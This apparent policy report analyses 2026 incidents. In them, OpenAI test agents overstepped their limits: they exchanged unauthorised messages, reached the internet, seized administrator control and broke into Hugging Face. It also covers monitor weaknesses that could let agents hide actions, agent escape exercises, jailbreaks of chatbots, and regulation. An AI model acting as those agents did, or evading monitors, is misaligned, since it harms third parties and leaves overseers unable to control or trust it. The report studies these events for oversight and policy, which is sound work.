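Manifold, a security company, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of disclosures fully explained the cause. The true median may well be longer, because some of the slowest cases are probably still secret. The delay also depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI disclosed its role 10 days after the break-in at Hugging Face, but 70 days after an agent first left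 a message for others on 12 May.

### The signs before the break-in

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August lists several occasions on which its staff saw part of the problem.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | Time before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Did not bring it to the leaders who later handled the incident | About 46 days |
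| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to the hacking test and the messages | Advised that the test need not stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed known weaknesses and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days |

The agents were back on the internet on 8 July, about a day after the tests resumed.

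The first sign came more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI acted quickly once it decided to. It blocked the test on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and had shut down nearly all work with that family of models by 23 July. It found and stopped one remaining version on 29 July. Even the six days after 5 July would have been enough to stop the test. But OpenAI was slow to decide to act, partly because the people who had seen the messages and the people who handled the July incident did not share what they knew.

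OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company was already using such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. A day's warning would have given staff time to stop the test, though not to find every copy of the model.

The claim is plausible, but it may overstate how well the system works. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and a detector adjusted to fit one incident will do well when tested on it. Staff could also have dismissed the alert, as they did on 27 June, and agents may find ways around the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds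 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The incident also showed that removing safeguards to measure a model's full ability makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI later found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Tests without such protections therefore need stronger isolation and closer monitoring than the developer's product does.

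### Pauses and a shelved release

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced a wider pause, which Heath (2026) describes in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. For two weeks the company suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

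Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and covered internal use of the most capable models as well as their training. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found. Training resumed on 1 October, but the company did not announce this until 23 October.

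The exercise also helped people outside OpenAI, because the agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying fault in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

Both pauses were short, lasting about 25 days in total. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% in 25 days. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

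OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI acted on this warning from its own tests before the model could do harm in public use. In November the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was also uncertain, but Inc. Russia (2026) notes that OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

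OpenAI has been searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of its records for incidents it missed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had warned more than 100 organisations by 26 September. The search has therefore turned up much more than the public knew about in July.

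State officials acted before the results were in. Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August to complain that the company had run the model without reasonable controls. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

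According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), California claims that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents. No court has yet tested these figures. If they are right, about two-thirds of the incidents had not been publicly disclosed, so any average disclosure time based on public cases makes disclosure look faster than it is.

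OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its internal systems. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage by models, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold some material. Outsiders may therefore learn more than before but still not hear about incidents outside the agreed scope.

### A weekly risks council

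Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, thinks the government needs a regular way to put such signs together. In her 2026 Oman Observer article, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, she proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models.

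The council would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals was, and what the government should do if it were true. Each week it would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in what it knew, and steps to reduce the risk. One senior White House official would receive it and decide what to do. The official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the gravest risks to the president. Easterly argues that this would need no new agency or law, and points to a programme at her old agency in which competing companies shared information about threats.

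Such a council would have held two weekly meetings between the alert of 27 June and the Hugging Face break-in on 11 July. But someone at OpenAI would have had to report the alert, and the company's own leaders didn't yet understand what the agents were doing. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so it could have begun and ended between two meetings. A weekly council is suited to spotting signs that build up over weeks, such as similar failures at several companies. It cannot replace an alarm inside the company, and Easterly's proposal does not give the responsible official the power to stop a company's test.

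### The problem of hindsight

Easterly compares the incidents of 2026 with the warning signs before several disasters. In the summer of 2001, before the September 11 attacks, US agencies had a memo about suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, knew that two Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and received a stream of reports about an imminent plot. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could damage the O-ring seals. Her other examples are the 2008 financial crisis and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident.

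Such comparisons are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once it has happened. Easterly acknowledges that ambiguous signs look unmistakable after a disaster. But all her examples are warnings that came before disasters, and she doesn't count similar warnings that no disaster followed.

Suppose that one week in 1,000 comes just before a disaster, and that a certain warning appears in 90% of those weeks and 10% of all others. Investigators looking back will find the warning before nine out of ten disasters, but officials who receive it in advance will see a disaster follow less than 1% of the time. The warning may still justify a quick check each time, but not declaring a national emergency.

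The US had a small false alarm of this kind in November, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry suspected superintelligence, though Mullin was 98% certain the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigations pointed to other causes, such as a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity. A council that asked every week for the most dangerous plausible explanation would hear many such theories. It could check its judgment by giving each theory a probability and later counting how often it had been right.

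A warning is better evidence of a mistake if somebody recorded it beforehand and it pointed to a particular action. The Challenger warning meets this standard best, because the engineers named the part and the conditions in which it might fail, and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. The signs before 11 September, as Easterly describes them, were spread across several reports and did not identify the date or the targets.

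The 27 June alert at OpenAI resembles the Challenger warning in some ways. Staff traced the activity to a particular test, considered stopping it and decided not to. However, a test of hacking is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking, so judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. The restart on 7 July is easier to fault without hindsight, because staff already knew that agents had taken over an internal service and resumed the tests before anyone fully understood how.

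OpenAI seems unsure how harshly to judge itself. Its technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signs "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the shorter summary, published the same day, says that they "should" have.

### Did ordinary correction work?

On a favourable reading, people learned from the year's incidents much as they learn from accidents in aviation. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or services. The companies closed the weaknesses they found and tightened their tests. In TechRadar, a manager at a security company stresses that the weaknesses were found in controlled tests before criminals could use similar methods widely. When another model reached the internet in September, OpenAI apparently responded within about a day.

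The less favourable reading is that OpenAI noticed the attack too late. Its alert sounded eight days after the break-in began, when the attack was already over. Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain high-level access across several groups of machines. The harm stayed small partly because the agents were looking for answers to a test. Agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data would have had several days to do so before their developer knew.

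CNAS (2026), a US think tank, called the incident a warning shot and cautioned in July that the public might be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI's later notices to more than 100 organisations support that suspicion. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to harm on that scale.

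The favourable reading is convincing for the harm that occurred, which was limited and mostly repairable. It is little reassurance about faster or irreversible harm, because in the Hugging Face case the victim noticed the attack before the developer did, and the developer began its main corrections only afterwards. Paging staff and pausing a test within 30 minutes would be fast enough for an attack that takes 13 hours to spread, if the monitors detect it. The quick response in September is encouraging, but it is a single case, involving limited internet access at a company already on high alert.

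## What do governments require before and after a model is released?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, California's law on frontier AI had been in force for six months, and the European Commission was three weeks from gaining the power to fine developers under the EU's AI Act. Neither law required anyone outside OpenAI to approve the research model that most of the agents ran on. US politicians have since proposed stricter rules, but none of the federal proposals had become law by the start of December.

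### The rules by function

A government can require a developer to assess a model before release, publish information about it, report incidents or submit to an outside audit. It can also give someone the power to stop a release. The table shows how the main rules and selected US proposals covered these measures as of 1 December 2026.

| Status | Rule | Assessment and disclosure before release | Incident reports | Outside check | Power to stop a release |
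|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | EU AI Act | Developer must evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | "Without undue delay" | Commission can test the model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Binding law | California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and transparency report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Framework must cover independent assessments | No approval needed |
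| Binding from 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Published safety framework | 72 hours | State oversight office | No approval needed |
| Binding law | Illinois' SB 315 | Published safety framework | Required | Annual audits from 2028 | No approval needed |
| Voluntary | EU Code of Practice | Safety report to the Commission's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators in most cases | Left to the Act |
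| Voluntary | US executive order of June 2026 | Government access for up to 30 days | None | Classified cyber tests | None on paper |
| Voluntary | White House accord | Internal controls | None | External auditor | None |
| Proposal | American AI Security Act | Government review of 30 to 60 days | None | National Security Agency | Release generally depends on following the agency's recommendations |
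| Proposal | Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, safety plans and public reports | Required | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

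These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs must divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than its model has reached, and the company must estimate when it will reach the next one. METR's *Safety & Security Framework*, a sample document for developers, applies tiers to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company itself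 decides whether the risk at each tier is acceptable, but must explain why to the AI Office.

The early notice gives the Commission some lead time, since a developer usually knows months ahead how much computing power it will use. But the Code requires the full safety report, which contains the evidence about danger, only by the time the developer puts the model on the market, and in some cases the developer can send an interim version first. The AI Office could therefore first read the report on the day of release. It could still restrict a hosted model after that, but it could not recall published weights.

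The rules are also weak on models used only inside a company. The Code asks companies to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but the Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market. They probably would not cover a research model that its developer never means to release.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A company has 2 days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity deadline has a weak legal basis. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a serious incident in terms of AI systems, not the models they contain. The Commission tried to fill this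 gap with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", but neither the guidelines nor the Code is binding. That wording clearly covers the theft of a model, but less clearly covers a model breaking into another company's computers.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also publish a transparency report with the results of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing or modifying a frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50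 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This schedule is useful for risks that develop slowly, but if the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, that length grows by about 68% between summaries. The office also has no power to stop the use described in the summaries.

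New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion.

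Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* notes that Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits of developers' compliance, starting in 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three requires developers to wait for approval before releasing a model.

California legislators tried to go further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, as of June 2026, the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Even these modest laws can make a voluntary practice mandatory, so that a company can't legally abandon it later.

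### Would faster reports have helped?

A shorter reporting deadline gives officials more time only if it is counted from a date before the harm. OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the company's hacking test on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. The table shows when a report would have been due if the deadline had been counted from each date.

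| Deadline | Source | Report due if the clock starts on 27 June | Report due if the clock starts on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | Proposal for California | 29 June | 22 July |
| 72 hours | New York, from 2027 | 30 June | 23 July |
| 5 days | EU Code, for cybersecurity breaches | 2 July | 25 July |
| 15 days | California | 12 July | 4 August |

With the later date, every report would have come after both the attack and OpenAI's public statement on 21 July. With the earlier date, officials would have had at least nine days' warning under three of the four deadlines, but California's would have passed during the attack.

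However, the June alert probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which lists four kinds. Three require physical injury, death or a catastrophe that has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but this excludes behaviour during a test designed to produce it. Agents exchanging messages without permission would have been a near miss, and the law does not clearly require near misses to be reported.

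The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure, has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only those that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involve systems offered to third parties. Either condition alone would probably have excluded the Hugging Face attack.

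A panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended the 48-hour deadline on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel also wants more kinds of incident reported and wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. Requiring reports on more kinds of incident would do more for early warning than the shorter deadline, though officials would also have to sort through many reports of harmless incidents.

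### Federal access without formal approval

The US government mostly relies on companies to let it test their models. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers supply versions with weaker safeguards so that it can measure what the models can do.

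On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that added a second, classified route. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes it as an "early look" at certain powerful models. Agencies test a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

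Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models, including Claude Fable 5, for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then had a two-week restricted release. De Mooy found no published criteria or timelines for the government's reviews and no legal basis for them, only official pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, claimed in August that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria.

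The US government can apparently block a model, and the Fable 5 order shows that it can act quickly and reverse its decision. But the order came after Anthropic had released the model, and it worked because Anthropic controlled access. Secret criteria are also of little use as an alert threshold, because a developer that doesn't know what will trigger a restriction can't prepare the safeguards that would avoid one.

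On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). These measures could apply to companies' internal use of models, which the executive order does not cover. But the accord is legally unenforceable, so an auditor who found a danger would still have to persuade the company to act.

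### What is before Congress

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would come closest to requiring a licence. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to let the National Security Agency review a covered model before its first release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline.

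That exception limits delay, but it also means a model could be released without a completed review because the agency is short of staff. If the agency could review two models at a time and took 60 days for each, it would finish about 12 reviews a year. Because substantial changes also require a review, a few active developers could easily need more than that.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, relies more on outside audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The official would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan is now reworking it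 so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed, and that the new version would add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The bill itself has not yet appeared.

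*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a document with no named author that circulated in November, proposes a national hazard scale for AI, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to define the levels and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners with full access to models and facilities would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while developers were still building the models. Makers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would also have to test it independently before deployment, and could face penalties for hiding serious risks.

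Examiners inside a company could spot a danger before the company starts using a model internally, while a review just before release would come too late to do so. The document does not specify whether they could halt training or only report what they found. Six months is also a long time to spend writing a scale for abilities that may double more than once before it is published.

Companies have proposed rules too. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, and that no other federal agency could suspend the model. This standard is hard to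 meet when test results are uncertain. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger, but a judge might not accept such evidence as proof of a foreseeable, near-term risk.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block unsafe ones. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. This is one of the few proposals that cover the period before release, when AI could speed up its own development. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

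Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' figures, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who favours strong regulation, thinks incident reporting and whistleblower protection might attract that many Republicans, but doubts that rules strict enough to slow AI development would.

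### The case against pre-approval

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues that no single licensing body could understand all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He also worries that such a body would hold too much power over the economy and that the AI industry or its opponents would put political pressure on it. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, but he does not want to leave everything to companies. He thinks private organisations could do much of the work of checking companies' safety claims.

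A narrow review would partly address this objection. The American AI Security Act covers a few severe dangers, so reviewers would not have to decide whether a model gives fair advice about loans. The political risk is harder to remove. De Mooy suggests borrowing from older export controls, under which the government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its assessment methods secret. The government could publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review without publishing the test.

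Private auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine are also their customers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. Newsom's panel recommended that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Gottheimer argues that private testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

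The weakness of current tests is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the main requirements of OpenAI's plan for mandatory federal testing depended on evaluation methods that did not yet exist. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the plan would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a release. This limits the damage from a faulty test, but it also lets developers ignore reliable results.

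Outside testers can easily find some weak safeguards with current methods. At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, had four undercover investigators try to get help planning a terrorist attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four chatbots within about 12 hours. This does not show that the answers would make an attack more likely to succeed than information already online.

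Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, wants to prohibit companies from releasing a model until they prove that its safeguards prevent such use. If the test were that no investigator could get past the safeguards in 12 hours, all four products would have failed. A law would have to define how much resistance is enough, or it would amount to a ban on releasing models.

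Delay is also a drawback. If a model stays at the frontier for six months before a better one replaces it, a 30-day review uses up about a sixth of that time, and a 60-day review a third. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, recommends that decisions to block a model be time-limited and as reversible as possible. A government could also let hospitals or network defenders use the model during the review, as long as its developer kept control of the weights.

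Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so requiring approval could protect them from competition. Most of the American rules deal with this by exempting smaller developers. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that have a very large model and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or have an AI research budget above $1 billion. But low revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous, and a small company could publish a dangerous model as open weights. A rule based on tested ability would close that gap, though someone would have to test small companies' models to know which ones it covered.

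## What can limit the damage if no warning comes?

Tests can miss a danger, and companies and governments can ignore a warning. Some precautions still help in these cases, because they limit the harm from any one release or prepare people for harm nobody predicted. Developers can release a model in stages, let defenders use it first, and keep the ability to switch it off. Governments can plan for emergencies and build resilience, the ability of a society to absorb harm and recover.

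### Staged release and rapid withdrawal

In a staged release, a developer gives a model first to its own staff, then to a small group of vetted users, and later to the public. A small stage limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt, but it is less likely to reveal the fault. Suppose one user in 100,000 sets off a serious failure each week. A trial with 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem in its first week, while a release to 100 million users would cause about 1,000 failures a week. Vetting also keeps most attackers out of the early stages, so the developer learns little from them about what attackers will do later.

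A developer can stop a release at any stage only while it hosts the model, because it cannot recall published weights. It can withdraw a hosted model very quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for everyone. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

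Anthropic complied but objected. It understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, and said the one it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt almost every new release. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. Switching off a model for everyone also takes it away from people who use it for defence. A developer that can suspend a single account or function can respond to a doubtful alarm with much less disruption.

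### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start. From 7 April 2026, about 50 organisations could use the model to look for flaws in important software. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's description of the programme, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

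The first members had nine weeks before Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, while the new members had about one week. Fable 5 was available to the public, but it had safeguards against hacking, so defenders kept some of their advantage for as long as those safeguards held.

Members quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

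Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned this software itself and reported flaws to the maintainers. The table compares the company's figures for May with those it published in November (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied them from the company's website. The figures in the table cover all Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

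| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three flaws a day. At that rate they would need almost four years to patch the rest, even if no new reports arrived. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

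Part of the backlog may not need patching. Anthropic sent 63% of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for them in that form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the software tool curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

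Flaws were found faster than people had time to check and repair them. The US government planned a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate this work. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that in August officials reduced it to a service for sorting flaw reports and removing duplicates. The smaller service could still save maintainers some work.

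None of these figures measures how many attacks the head start prevented. Software companies were fixing far more flaws in 2026 whether or not they used Mythos Preview. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes that Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and credits AI tools in general for the increase. It adds that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued worldwide that year were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers were known to have used. The programme's value therefore depends on whether it led to fixes for the few flaws that attackers would have used, which nobody has measured.

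### How long a head start lasts

Defenders lose their head start when attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards, most likely an open-weight one. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models overall. AISI put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. A lag of four to seven months from 7 April 2026 would end between early August and early November.

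Open-weight models may take longer to match an unusually capable model. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the trend, they would match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement, between March and June 2027. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

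The lag is useful for early warning because defenders do not have to predict a new capability. Even if a closed model's abilities surprise everyone, defenders then know roughly how long they have before anyone can download a similar model. They lose that time if someone steals the closed model or its developer keeps its abilities secret.

Several months can be enough to repair software. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and the industry usually gives users about 45 days to install a patch before publishing details of the flaw, which makes about two months in total. The first members had nine weeks, just long enough to patch flaws they found in the first few days and for users to install the patches. A four-month lag would leave time for flaws found in the first two months, if someone was free to fix them.

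Publishing a patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which AI turns new patches into working attacks without human help. Anyone who waits the full 45 days to install a patch may be exposed for most of that time.

Preparing for a biological attack takes far longer. Scientists developed the first Covid-19 vaccines exceptionally quickly, but the first authorisation still came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and manufacturers then needed many more months to supply the world. If a new model made biological attacks easier and an open-weight version followed four months later, no vaccine programme that began when the first model appeared would finish in time. Vaccine developers would also need to know which pathogen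 to target.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore recommend that governments start preparing before such a model exists. They suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new pathogens and stockpiling protective equipment. Masks and ventilation work against many airborne diseases, so a government can buy them without predicting which disease will spread. They would also be useful in a natural pandemic, which makes the cost easier to justify if the AI threat never appears.

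### Emergency plans and powers

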